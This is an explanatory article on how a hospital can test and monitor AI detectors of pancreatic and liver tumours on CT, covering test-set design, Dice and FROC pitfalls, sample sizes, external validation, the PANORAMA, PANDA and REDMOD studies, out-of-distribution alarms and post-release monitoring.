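Every test scan also needs a reliable diagnosis to compare with the detector's result. Without follow-up, a cancer that the radiologist missed and the detector found would count as a false alarm. *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes PANDA, which detects pancreatic lesions on scans taken without contrast dye. In the main tests, the researchers confirmed lesions with tissue samples and counted a pancreas as normal only if the patient was still free of pancreatic disease two years later. *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic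 cancer detection* (Alves, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2025) reports the PANORAMA study of cancer detection on contrast scans, which required tissue results or at least three years of follow-up.

The cancer-free group should include healthy people and people with pancreatic cysts or chronic pancreatitis, a lasting inflammation of the gland. Both conditions can produce dark areas or widened ducts, so they are likely to cause more false alarms than a healthy gland.

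Scans with and without cancer should come from the same scanners and protocols, so that the detector can't tell them apart by their source. Contrast timing can cause a similar problem within a single hospital. If staff add a pancreatic-phase scan mainly when they suspect cancer, the detector can use the phase to predict the disease. The hospital should therefore test how well the detector distinguishes patients with cancer from those without it separately in each phase it uses.

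A test plan for the pancreas might contain these groups:

| Scans | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Cancers of 2 cm or more | Sensitivity for larger tumours |
| Cancers under 2 cm | Sensitivity for tumours that surgeons have the best chance of removing |
| Cysts, pancreatitis and other benign disease | False alarms when the pancreas looks abnormal |
| Healthy pancreas, with follow-up | False alarms when the pancreas looks normal |
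| Several thousand consecutive scans | Share of alarms that are correct in daily work |
| The old liver test set | Liver tumours that only the previous detector finds |

The test results need a separate row for small cancers because most collections contain few of them. *Artificial intelligence detection of pancreatic cancer* (Hunsaker, Osta and Virostko, 2026) reports that the median tumour in PANORAMA was 30.7 mm across and only 6 per cent of tumours were at stage T1 (2 cm or less). A single sensitivity for all tumours in such a set mostly reflects performance on the large ones. The paper also cites earlier studies in which detectors found between 63 and 80 per cent of pancreatic cancers under 2 cm, a lower share than among larger tumours.

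### How a good Dice score can hide missed tumours

A detector can match clinicians on average Dice score and still miss every small tumour. Suppose a test has 100 patients with one pancreatic tumour each. The detector outlines the 80 larger tumours with a Dice score of 0.80 and misses the 20 small ones, which score 0. Its average is 0.64, slightly above the 0.63 agreement between two clinicians on the Decathlon tumours.

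Some teams pool the voxels of all patients before calculating the score, which hides missed tumours even more. If each large tumour has 20,000 voxels and each small one 2,000, the pooled score is about 0.79, so missing the tumours in a fifth of the patients lowers it by only about 0.01.

Dice also works poorly on healthy scans. When the true and predicted masks are both empty, the formula gives 0/0, so the software needs a convention. If it counts this case as a perfect 1, a program that returns an empty mask for everyone averages 0.90 in a test of 90 healthy people and 10 cancer patients. If it leaves healthy scans out, false alarms on them don't affect the score.

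The Dice score is still useful for judging how well the detector outlines a tumour it has found, for example when doctors want to measure the tumour's growth. To test detection, the hospital should count the tumours found and the false alarms.

### Plotting sensitivity against false alarms

A lower alarm threshold finds more tumours but also adds false marks. To see the exchange, the engineer tries many thresholds and calculates two quantities at each:

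sensitivity = tumours marked / all tumours

false alarms per scan = false marks on cancer-free scans / number of cancer-free scans

A free-response receiver operating characteristic (FROC) curve plots the fraction of tumours the detector finds against the average number of false marks per scan. Some teams count false marks only on tumour-free scans, while many also count those on scans that contain a tumour, so two curves are comparable only if both follow the same rule.

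The table shows three points on the curve of an invented detector, tested on 100 tumours and 200 cancer-free scans.

| Threshold | Tumours found | False marks | False alarms per scan | Cancer-free patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 52 | 4 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 75 | 40 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.2 | 84 | 200 | 1.0 | 63% |

The last column assumes that false marks fall at random among the patients. With an average of λ marks per scan, the share of patients who get at least one is

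1 − e^(−λ)

At a rate of 0.2 false marks per scan, the detector raises an alarm for nearly one healthy person in five. To keep that share at 1 per cent, it may produce only about one false mark per 100 scans. False marks probably cluster in patients with cysts or inflammation, so the true share is somewhat lower than the formula gives.

The ordinary ROC curve counts patients instead of marks. It plots the share of cancer patients flagged against the share of cancer-free patients flagged, and the area under it is the AUC. If the detector misses a tumour in the head of the pancreas but marks a harmless spot in the tail, the patient still counts as correctly flagged. A mark on the swollen duct beside a tumour would alert a radiologist to the cancer, but under a strict overlap rule it counts as one miss and one false alarm. The hospital should decide before the test how to count such marks.

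An AUC also averages over thresholds that no hospital would use. Two detectors with the same AUC can find very different numbers of cancers at a tolerable rate of false alarms. The engineer should therefore choose one threshold on the validation scans and report the test results at that threshold. Cao and colleagues did this for PANDA, choosing the threshold that gave its detection stage a specificity of 99 per cent in cross-validation on the training patients.

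### How many cancers the test needs

The precision of a measured sensitivity depends on the number of cancers in the test. To estimate a sensitivity s to within a margin d, with 95 per cent confidence, the test needs about

n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / d²

For a sensitivity near 75 per cent and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or about 288 cancers. Halving the margin requires four times as many cancers. With only 30 cancers, the margin is about 15 points. A test of that size can reject a detector that finds nothing, by the rule of three, but cannot distinguish a sensitivity of 70 per cent from one of 80 per cent.

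The hospital needs 288 cancers in each group it wants to report with that precision. When Cao and colleagues tested PANDA at the hospital that supplied the training scans, they had only 14 cancers under 2 cm. PANDA found 85.7 per cent of them, with a 95 per cent interval from 64 to 100 per cent, which is too wide to tell whether it misses a third of small cancers or none. At nine other centres they had 283 cancers of this size, and PANDA found 92.2 per cent, with an interval from 89.0 to 95.4 per cent.

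Few hospitals can collect 288 small pancreatic cancers. In one of PANDA's later tests, 44 of 16,420 consecutive patients had pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma. At that rate, a hospital would need about 107,000 patients to find 288 cancers, which would take far too long. A practical test therefore measures sensitivity on known cancers gathered over many years and from several partners, and measures false alarms on an unselected series. The unselected series is easier to collect because about 1,520 cancer-free patients are enough to estimate a specificity near 99 per cent to within half a percentage point.

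### Repeating the liver test

If one retrained network covers both organs, the hospital has to run the old and new detectors on the same liver scans to check whether retraining has made the network worse at finding liver tumours.

Suppose the test has 200 liver tumours, of which the old detector finds 150 and the new one 144. The 3-point loss could come from many changes in both directions or from a few in one. Say that only the old detector finds b = 10 of the tumours and only the new one finds c = 4. With n = 200, the 95 per cent margin around the loss is

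1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

which comes to 3.6 points. The true change may be anything from a slight gain to a loss of 6.6 points.

The hospital should decide in advance the largest loss it would accept, known as the non-inferiority margin. If the margin is 5 points, the test above does not show that the new detector is good enough, even though the measured loss was only 3 points. The hospital would then need to add liver scans or keep the old network for the liver. A radiologist should also look at the ten lost tumours, since missing ten small metastases matters more than missing ten blurred edges of a large mass.

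A hospital that runs separate networks for the liver and the pancreas needs only a brief liver check, to confirm that the liver network's output is unchanged. But the two networks' false alarms add up, so the test should count false alarms from the combined system.

### How much accuracy falls at other hospitals

The test should include scans from other hospitals because most radiology models do worse on them. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (2022) covers 86 algorithms. Of these, 81 per cent lost some performance on outside data, 49 per cent lost at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 24 per cent lost at least 0.10. None of the study characteristics examined was associated with the size of the loss, so a developer can't readily predict it from a study's design.

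A newer review found a smaller loss in performance, but from much less evidence. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for CT and MRI studies from 2022 to 2025 that tested a diagnostic model both where it was developed and elsewhere. Only six of 342 records met their criteria. The median loss in AUC was about 0.03, but only four of the six studies reported an AUC for both settings.

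Suleman and colleagues also warn of falls in specificity of up to 24 percentage points. That figure comes from one study of neck fractures, where specificity dropped from 94 to 70 per cent on older trauma patients while sensitivity hardly changed. In the other three studies with figures for both settings, specificity rose in two and fell by one point in the third. A large fall is therefore possible but not typical. It is still a concern for the pancreas, because cysts become more common with age and an older group of patients could bring many more false alarms.

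Published averages may also be too favourable. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8 per cent of studies had tested outside their own data, and suggests that teams with stronger methods may be more inclined to do so. A typical unpublished detector could therefore lose more than 0.03.

These reviews mostly concern models that classify disease, so neither average applies directly to pancreatic tumour detection. But their findings are consistent with the tests of pancreas outlining, in which PanSegNet lost between 5 and 10 Dice points on image collections it was not trained on.

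### PANORAMA and contrast scans

PANORAMA is the closest published test to the one a hospital with contrast scans would run. Alves and colleagues organised it as an open competition in which teams of developers shared a set of scans. The resulting system was trained on scans from 2,224 patients and tuned on scans from 86, from four centres in the Netherlands and the United States. The test set, which the organisers kept from the developers, included 1,130 patients from five centres in the Netherlands, Sweden and Norway. Of these patients, 406 had ductal adenocarcinoma.

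On the full test set, the system reached an AUC of 0.92, with an interval from 0.90 to 0.93. Sixty-eight radiologists from 12 countries also assessed a subset of 391 patients. Their pooled AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.92 for the system. Alves and colleagues had registered the comparison in advance, with a non-inferiority margin of 0.05, so they couldn't later choose a measure that favoured the system.

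Hunsaker and colleagues note, however, that the radiologists lacked the usual clinical history, earlier scans and laboratory results, and had no colleagues to consult. The radiologists also knew they were looking for pancreatic cancer, which may have improved their results compared with reading routine scans, where nobody suspects it.

The system had to produce a map of suspicious areas as well as a score for each patient, but Hunsaker and colleagues found no published evaluation of these maps. The AUC does not show whether the system marked the tumours or responded to a widened duct. A hospital that wants marks on the scan would have to test them itself. It would also need to test more small tumours, because if 6 per cent of the 406 test cancers were at stage T1, there were only about 24, too few to measure sensitivity to within 15 percentage points.

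At the setting Hunsaker and colleagues discuss, the system's specificity was 84.6 per cent, meaning that it wrongly flagged 15.4 per cent of patients without cancer. In the test, 37 per cent of the patients whose scans the radiologists read had cancer, far more than in any group a hospital would screen. Among people with a strong family history of the disease, the share is about 1.56 per cent. In 1,000 such people, the system would raise about 152 false alarms, so even if it found all 16 cancers, fewer than one alarm in ten would be correct.

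### PANDA and consecutive patients

PANDA has gone through the largest tests of any pancreas detector, although on a different kind of scan, taken without contrast dye. Cao and colleagues trained it on 3,208 patients from one Shanghai centre. Tumours are hard to see on these scans, so radiologists outlined them on contrast scans of the same patients, and software transferred the outlines. One network locates the pancreas, a second detects lesions and a third classifies them by type.

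In the nine outside centres, with 5,337 patients, PANDA detected lesions of any type with a sensitivity of 93.3 per cent and a specificity of 98.8 per cent. Its AUC fell only from 0.996 in internal testing to 0.984, a smaller drop than would be expected from either review of external validation. Using scans without contrast dye may have limited the drop, because there is no contrast timing to vary between hospitals. For the same reason, a hospital that uses contrast scans can't assume that PANDA's figures would apply to its scans.

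Cao and colleagues also compared PANDA with radiologists. Its sensitivity for identifying ductal adenocarcinoma was 34.1 percentage points higher than that of 33 readers who looked at scans without contrast dye. This comparison somewhat favours PANDA, since radiologists don't normally diagnose this cancer without contrast. PANDA's advantage was 13.0 points over 15 pancreas specialists who had contrast scans of the same patients.

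In a test of PANDA on chest CT, some patients' cancers lay entirely outside the image because chest scans often cut off part of the pancreas. PANDA still flagged three-quarters of these patients, apparently from indirect signs such as a widened duct. This is rare evidence that a detector trained on enough real cancers can learn to use such signs.

The most informative test used consecutive patients from ordinary hospital work, including check-ups and emergencies. In the first round of 16,420 patients, PANDA found 42 of the 44 ductal adenocarcinomas, a sensitivity of 95.5 per cent. It raised 33 false alarms for this cancer, so its specificity was 99.8 per cent and 56 per cent of its alarms were correct. Sensitivity for lesions of all types was lower, at 84.6 per cent, mainly because PANDA missed 25 benign cysts, most of them under 1 cm.

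Specificity depended partly on what the team counted as a false alarm. PANDA flagged 156 patients who had no pancreatic lesion on record. Specialists reviewed them and decided that 80 had another disease in or near the pancreas that deserved attention. Excluding those 80 raised the specificity for lesions from 99.0 to 99.5 per cent. The adjustment is reasonable if the findings help the patients, but another hospital should report both figures.

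Cao and colleagues then trained PANDA further on its mistakes and tested the new version, PANDA Plus, on 4,110 other patients. It produced over 80 per cent fewer false alarms than the original at the same sensitivity, with an adjusted specificity of 99.9 per cent. The test needed new patients because any scan used to improve a detector becomes part of its training data.

The paper's abstract gives a sensitivity of 92.9 per cent and a specificity of 99.9 per cent for lesions in all 20,530 patients. The results of the separate rounds don't support those figures for the whole group, because the first version missed 28 lesions in the first round. Even if the second round had missed none, the combined sensitivity would be only about 92 per cent. The abstract's figures probably describe PANDA Plus on the smaller group.

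### REDMOD and cancers nobody can see yet

REDMOD, which Mukherjee and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic published in *Gut* in April 2026, looks for cancer before even an expert rereading the scan can see a mass. It outlines the pancreas, measures 40 features of its texture and structure, and returns a risk score for the patient. It doesn't mark tumours, so its sensitivity is not comparable with a tumour detector's.

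HealthDay's *AI model IDs pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma at prediagnostic stage* (2026) describes how researchers trained REDMOD on 969 patients, 156 of whom later developed pancreatic cancer, and tested it on 493 others, including 63 who later developed it. REDMOD flagged 73.0 per cent of these 63 patients, at a median of 475 days before diagnosis, while radiologists flagged 38.9 per cent. With 63 cancers in the test, the margin of error for REDMOD's sensitivity is about 11 percentage points.

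Some of the gap between REDMOD and the radiologists may reflect a different balance between misses and false alarms. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT*, the two radiologists had higher specificity in some comparisons. REDMOD's lead was wider on scans from more than two years before diagnosis, at 68 per cent against 23 per cent, but the researchers caution that these groups were small.

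Specificity was 81.3 per cent in an outside group of 539 people and 87.5 per cent in another of 80. Neither group was used to estimate sensitivity, so that estimate comes only from the single test set.

### From a test set to 10,000 scans

REDMOD's figures show how different a detector can look once cancer becomes rare. The share of alarms that are correct, or positive predictive value, is

PPV = sπ / [sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)]

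where s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and π the share of patients with cancer. In the test set, 63 of 493 patients went on to develop cancer. At REDMOD's specificity there of 81.1 per cent, that means 46 correct alarms and about 81 false ones, so 36 per cent of alarms were correct.

This example uses 10,000 scans with 50 cancers, a sensitivity of 73 per cent and the specificity of 81.3 per cent from the larger outside group.

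| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 50 | 9,950 |
| Alarm | about 36 | about 1,860 |
| No alarm | about 14 | about 8,090 |

Doctors would have to follow up about 52 people flagged by REDMOD for each cancer found. A scan that shows no tumour would not rule out cancer, because REDMOD flags cancers that are not yet visible. The researchers have not worked out how doctors should investigate these alarms.

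Higher sensitivity would hardly help, because even if the program found all 50 cancers, only 2.6 per cent of its alarms would be correct. At the original sensitivity, specificity would have to reach 96.7 per cent for one alarm in ten to be correct. With PANDA Plus's specificity of 99.9 per cent, there would be only about ten false alarms in the whole group.

The same calculation matters for the scores a detector displays. When a well-calibrated detector gives patients a 20 per cent probability of cancer, one in five of them has it. A detector developed on patients of whom about 30 per cent had cancer, as in PANORAMA, will usually give probabilities that are far too high for a general hospital population. Khan, Belhaj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, found that pancreatic AI studies almost always report an AUC but rarely check calibration. A hospital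 can use its consecutive series to correct the probabilities before doctors see them.

### Results from patients followed forward in time

All the results so far come from scans taken before the test began. In a prospective test, the detector runs on new patients and its alarms can change their care. PANDA has been used this way the most. *AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China*, a New York Times report by Wang, describes its use at a hospital in Ningbo from November 2024. By the time of the report, it had analysed more than 180,000 abdominal or chest scans and raised about 1,400 alerts. Doctors decided that some 300 of these needed follow-up. The programme helped them detect about two dozen pancreatic cancers, 14 at an early stage.

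About one alert in 58 therefore led to a cancer diagnosis, or one in 12 after the doctors' review. Cao and colleagues had predicted that one alarm in ten would be correct in the general population, with about 100 false alarms per 100,000 people. At Ningbo, over 750 alerts per 100,000 scans did not lead to a cancer diagnosis. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the Ningbo alerts may include cysts and inflammation that PANDA correctly flagged as abnormal. Even so, the hospital did not have enough staff to contact every patient who needed follow-up.

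The report doesn't include the number of cancers that PANDA missed, so PANDA's sensitivity in Ningbo is unknown. The 14 early cancers also don't show how many patients benefited, since doctors might have found some of them anyway.

A trial led by Zhejiang University randomly assigns radiologists to read scans with or without PANDA Plus, according to MedPath's *Research of the Application of Pancreatic Cancer Screening Artificial Intelligence Model*. BiotechHunter's copy of the trial record lists a planned enrolment of one million people and a completion date of October 2026. No results appear to be public yet. Mayo Clinic researchers are moving to a prospective study of REDMOD called AI-PACED, which will follow people at raised risk and record early detection, false positives and clinical outcomes.

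In an October 2026 review, Khan and colleagues found no study showing that using AI led to earlier-stage diagnosis, more operations or longer survival in pancreatic cancer. A hospital's own test can't show these benefits either, but it can include a trial period in which the detector runs on new scans without affecting care. Radiologists read those scans as usual, and a separate team compares their reports with the detector's marks and promptly passes on any suspected cancer that the radiologists missed.

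## Recognising scans the detector was not built for

Even a detector that passes its tests will receive scans that the tests did not cover. For example, the old liver detector returns an empty mask for a patient with a healthy liver and a pancreatic tumour. A busy reader may take this to mean that the patient has no tumour, although the detector did not examine the pancreas.

Such silent failures are harder to catch than absurd output. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, ran a lung-tumour network on 82 CT scans of people with a healthy pancreas. It marked a lung tumour in about two-thirds of them, which a radiologist would notice at once, and returned an empty mask for the other 34 per cent. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan suggest treating an empty mask as an alarm, because fewer than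 3 of 98 scans from lung-cancer patients produced one. But all those patients had confirmed tumours. Most people who have an abdominal scan have no liver tumour, so the same rule would flag most patients scanned with a liver detector.

The network's own probabilities don't help much either. They come from its raw scores zₖ for each label k through the softmax formula:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

The softmax probabilities always add up to 1 across the labels the network knows, which do not include "not examined". Suppose a voxel in a pancreatic tumour scores 8 for background and 1 each for liver and liver tumour. The probability of background is then 0.998. Training on LiTS rewards this output everywhere outside the liver, so the high probability is not evidence that the pancreas is healthy.

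### Checking the scan and stating what the program examined

The simplest safeguard is to check each scan before the detector runs. A CT file's header records the type of scan, the slice thickness and usually the body part, so a program can reject scans outside the range the hospital tested. This would stop many misrouted scans, which Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan list among the common failures in use. Headers can be wrong or incomplete, so the program should check the image too. For example, an air reading far from −1,000 HU suggests an uncorrected offset.

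A network that outlines organs can then show which ones are in view. If the liver mask reaches the first or last slice, the scan probably cuts off part of the liver. A liver volume far below the usual 1.6 litres suggests an incomplete scan, earlier surgery or a failed outline. The pancreas needs the same check, especially on chest scans.

The program can also use these outlines to list what it examined in its report. An ordinary mask assigns 0 both to tissue that the detector examined and found clear and to tissue outside its task. An engineer can give tissue outside the task its own value and have the program print a line for each organ, such as "Liver: examined in full, no suspected tumour marked" and "Pancreas: not examined by this program". If the top of the liver is missing from the scan, the liver line should include this.

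A scope statement helps only if people read it. Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection*, warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a program that is usually right. They cite a liver-outlining network whose results were clinically acceptable in 96 per cent of test cases. The two scans it handled badly showed a stent and fluid in the abdomen, neither of which had appeared in its training data. A reader used to good results could overlook such a case. The scope statement should therefore appear beside the result, where the reader is already looking.

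### Thresholds on the network's confidence

An alarm based on confidence flags a scan when the network's probabilities are less decisive than usual. It adds almost no computation, because the network already computes the probabilities.

In *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023) tested this idea and eight others on a network that outlines lung nodules. They set each alarm to accept 95 per cent of ordinary chest scans, then counted how many unfamiliar scans it also accepted. Random guessing would accept 95 per cent of the unfamiliar scans too. An alarm based on entropy, which is high when the network's probabilities are close to even, accepted 56 per cent of head scans and 78 per cent of liver scans from LiTS.

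Vasiliuk and colleagues averaged the entropy over the voxels the network marked. If it marked none, they set the score to 0, which means complete certainty. They point out that this score can't rank scans with empty masks or reflect anything outside the marked area. Both limitations apply when a liver detector misses a pancreatic tumour.

Averaging over the whole scan also makes low confidence within a small tumour hard to detect. If the network gave its chosen label a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.999 at all 7,000 voxels of a 2 cm tumour, the average over the scan's 113 million voxels would fall by just 0.000025. Ordinary differences between patients would hide a change that small.

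### Distance from the training data

Other alarms compare the encoder's features for the new scan with those for the training scans. The most common measure is the Mahalanobis distance D:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of features for the new scan and μ is the average list for the training scans. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies and which features tend to rise and fall together.

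Take two features with an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The formula becomes

D² = (x₁² + x₂² − 1.8x₁x₂) / 0.19

Scan A has the features (2, 2) and scan B has (2, −2). Both lie 2.8 units from the average in a straight line, but A's Mahalanobis distance is 2.1 and B's is 8.9. B's is larger because the two features normally rise and fall together, whereas in B one is above average and the other below. If the features follow a normal distribution, 95 per cent of ordinary scans lie within a Mahalanobis distance of 2.45, so the alarm accepts A and flags B.

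González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation*, used this measure as an alarm for an nnU-Net trained on 160 chest scans. They took the features from the end of the encoder, calculated a distance for each patch and averaged the distances over the scan. On 70 chest scans from two other collections, this alarm missed 4 per cent, while six alarms based on the network's output missed between 77 and 90 per cent. The distance-based alarm missed 7 per cent of spleen scans and no colon scans, but 45 per cent of ordinary scans with artificially added image artefacts.

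The alarm also wrongly flagged more scans than expected from its threshold. González and colleagues set it to accept 95 per cent of the training scans, but judging by their error rates, it flagged about 5 of the 39 ordinary test scans, or 13 per cent. A network's features probably fit the scans it trained on better than new ones, so a hospital should set the threshold using scans kept out of training.

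Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan compared the distance with softmax confidence and with their own method, RF-Deep. RF-Deep takes features from around each predicted tumour and trains a random forest, a set of decision trees, to separate ordinary from unfamiliar scans. Twenty examples of each can be enough to train it. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar scans that each alarm missed when set to accept 95 per cent of lung-cancer scans.

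| Unfamiliar scans | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance | RF-Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, blood clot in the lung | 38.4 | 45.1 | 15.2 |
| Chest, patients without COVID-19 | 49.3 | 58.5 | 25.5 |
| Kidney cancer | 23.3 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| Healthy pancreas | 34.3 | 2.8 | 0 |

The distance worked very well on scans of the wrong body region but did worse than plain confidence on chest scans without lung cancer. RF-Deep did better on those chest scans, partly because it had trained on similar examples. It also missed only 10 per cent of breast-cancer scans, which were absent from its training. It was weaker when the lung network had marked only a small region, missing 69 per cent of such blood-clot scans when it had to work without knowing which disease to expect.

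Vasiliuk and colleagues built a simpler alarm from a histogram of each scan's brightness values, without using a neural network. It caught every head scan and about half of the liver scans. An alarm that used a distance based on the network's features caught 87 per cent of the liver scans. But each of the nine alarms tested missed at least 73 per cent of chest scans from other scanners.

Detecting poor output on ordinary liver CT has worked less well. Woodland and colleagues used an nnU-Net to outline the liver on 248 CT scans and tried to pick out the 22 whose outlines had a Dice score below 0.95. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUC between 0.41 and 0.68, depending on how they compressed the features, while softmax confidence reached 0.72. Many of these failures were mild, which may have made them hard to recognise.

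On MRI, the distance reached AUCs of 0.85 to 0.96 with the best compression. The 0.96 depends heavily on just three outlines, the only ones of the 352 in that test that counted as good. An earlier version of the work, *Dimensionality Reduction for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation* (2023), reduced each MRI scan to two numbers and still picked out most of the poor liver outlines, but in a test of only 27 scans.

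### Disagreement between models and predicted quality

Because a detector can succeed on unfamiliar scans and fail on familiar ones, Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, tested how well different scores identify poor masks. Their six datasets covered brain and kidney tumours, the heart, the prostate and COVID-19. For each score, they rejected the least certain scans, measured the average error (1 minus the Dice score) on the rest, and averaged the results over every possible threshold.

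Suppose eight masks have a Dice score of 0.9 and two have 0.2. The average error (1 minus Dice) of the accepted masks is 0.24 if the hospital accepts all ten, 0.10 if the alarm rejects the two bad ones, and 0.275 if it rejects two good ones instead.

The best method overall was to train five networks from different random starting points and compare their masks. For M networks with masks A₁ to A_M, the agreement is the average Dice score over all pairs:

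agreement = [2 / (M(M − 1))] Σ Dice(Aᵢ, Aⱼ), for i < j

Five networks give ten pairs. On the kidney and COVID-19 data, this method lowered the average error by more than 0.1 compared with the average entropy of a single network. Part of the gain came because the five networks together produced better masks. The Mahalanobis distance was the best method for recognising unfamiliar scans on most datasets, but it was not among the best for finding poor masks.

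Networks can also agree on a mistake. In one kidney case, all five marked the same wrong region outside the kidneys, so their agreement was high and did not reveal the failure. Five liver networks trained on LiTS would probably all miss a pancreatic tumour, since none of the liver networks in the cross-organ test found more than 3 per cent of such tumours. If all five returned empty masks, many programs would score that as perfect agreement.

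Another approach trains a separate network to predict the Dice score from a scan and its mask. In the benchmark by Zenk and colleagues, this approach often ranked third, but it did poorly on the COVID-19 data and on the prostate data, which had only 26 training cases. A predictor trained on liver results would also overlook a pancreatic tumour, because it has learned that an empty mask is correct when the liver is clear. Correcting this would require scans with known pancreatic tumours, and a hospital that has those can use them to train a pancreas detector.

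### An ordinary scan with a tumour in another organ

Most of these tests check whether the scan as a whole is unusual. An abdominal scan with a pancreatic tumour may be ordinary for a liver detector, because it shows the right body region in the usual contrast phase, with a normal liver. The training scans also contained a pancreas, and the tumour changes only a few thousand voxels.

Averaging the distances hides a difference confined to a small part of the scan, even if the features respond to it. Suppose a scan has 100 patches. If the patch containing the tumour has a distance of 9 and the other 99 have a distance of 2, the average is 2.07. Using the highest distance instead would pick out the tumour patch, but it would also flag many patients with an unusual loop of bowel or an old surgical clip. González and colleagues report that their alarm missed scans that were ordinary except for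 small or unusual lesions, which caused the network to fail.

The closest evidence is *Devil is in the Queries* (2023), in which Yuan, Xia and colleagues tried to locate unfamiliar tumours within otherwise ordinary scans. They trained networks on common tumours and other lesions of the pancreas or liver and tested them on patients with rarer types. Their method, MaxQuery, compares each voxel with patterns learned in training and gives the voxel a high anomaly score if none fits well. The table shows how well the scores separated voxels of unfamiliar tumours from other voxels.

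| Organ and method | AUC | Other voxels flagged when 95% of tumour voxels are caught |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreas, softmax confidence | 0.54 | 86% |
| Pancreas, MaxQuery | 0.83 | 46% |
| Liver, softmax confidence | 0.75 | 70% |
| Liver, MaxQuery | 0.89 | 24% |

MaxQuery was much better than confidence, but it still flagged 46 per cent of other voxels, which makes it of little use to a radiologist. The pancreas network also had the advantage of training on hundreds of labelled pancreatic lesions, which a liver detector would not have. Yuan and colleagues scored each patient by averaging the anomaly scores within the regions that the network had marked as tumour, so a liver detector that marks nothing in the pancreas would have no region there to score.

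The way researchers score alarms can hide the problem too. Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023), in *Redesigning Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images*, propose judging an alarm by how much lost accuracy it prevents:

expected performance drop = average of (S₀ − S) × a

S₀ is the network's usual score and S is its score on an unfamiliar scan. The switch a is 1 if the alarm accepts the scan and 0 if it flags it. When the lung-nodule network received liver scans, the drop was 0.47 without an alarm and 0.06 with the best one. Measuring the drop is more useful than counting the unfamiliar scans an alarm flags, because flagging scans the network handles well does not improve the alarm's result. But this measure treats anything outside the network's task as background. An empty mask from a liver detector therefore counts as correct on a scan with a pancreatic tumour, and flagging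 that scan does not improve the alarm's result either.

The scope statement is the most dependable safeguard in this case because it works even if the program does not detect a problem. It lists the pancreas as not examined, so the radiologist knows to check it. Adding a pancreas detector fills that gap, but the report should still list the kidneys, stomach and adrenal glands as not examined.

### Monitoring after release

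Whatever monitoring the law requires, a hospital needs some of its own, because scanners, protocols and patients change. The easiest figure to track is the share of scans that the detector flags. If the usual share is p and the hospital scans n patients a month, the monthly share should nearly always lie within

p ± 3√[p(1 − p) / n]

If a detector usually flags 2 per cent of scans and reads 1,000 a month, staff should investigate any month with fewer than 7 alarms or more than 33. This check can reveal a broken pipeline or a sharp rise in false alarms, but it is poor at detecting missed cancers. In PANDA's first series of consecutive patients, about 2.7 in 1,000 had pancreatic cancer. If the detector stopped finding these cancers, monthly alarms would fall from 20 to about 17, well within the limits.

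The hospital can get an earlier warning by tracking how many scans come from each scanner and contrast phase, along with the slice thickness and the average brightness of the liver and pancreas. For instance, if the pancreas becomes 15 HU darker from one month to the next, staff may have changed the timing of the dye. A change in these figures is a good reason to retest the detector on recent scans with known diagnoses, though it doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen. After a software update, engineers should also rerun the detector on a fixed set of old scans and compare the new masks with the previous ones.

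Some tools try to estimate accuracy without any new labels. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, describe one called MOVAL. If the network's probabilities are well calibrated, they reveal how many errors to expect. The estimated Dice score is

estimated Dice = 2 × (sum of p over marked voxels) / (number of marked voxels + sum of p over all voxels)

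Suppose the detector marks 800 voxels with an average tumour probability of 0.75, so their probabilities add up to 600. If the probabilities over the whole scan add up to 1,000, the estimate is (2 × 600) / (800 + 1,000), or 0.67.

Raw probabilities are usually too high, so MOVAL first adjusts them using labelled scans from the original source. It adjusts them separately for each label because networks tend to be overconfident about common labels and underconfident about rare ones. In tests on brain, heart and prostate MRI, it more than halved the error of earlier estimates. *Performance Estimation for Supervised Medical Image Segmentation Models on Unlabeled Data* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses UniverSeg, the model that learns a task from a few example masks, for the same purpose.

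MOVAL assumes that its adjustment of the detector's probabilities still holds on new scans. That is plausible after a moderate change of scanner, which is the kind of shift MOVAL mainly addresses, but not after a change of organ. MOVAL also leaves the background probabilities unadjusted, because most background voxels are easy and adjusting them made the results unstable. If a liver detector gives a pancreatic tumour a background probability of 0.998, the estimate counts almost none of that tumour as missed.

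Only later diagnoses can show which cancers the detector missed. Reviewers can start from patients diagnosed with pancreatic cancer and look up what the detector marked on their scans from the previous year. A radiologist who does not know the detector's result should then judge whether the tumour was visible at the time. This is more efficient than checking a random sample of empty masks, because at PANDA's cancer rate and a sensitivity of 75 per cent, 1,000 scans with empty masks would contain fewer than one missed cancer on average.

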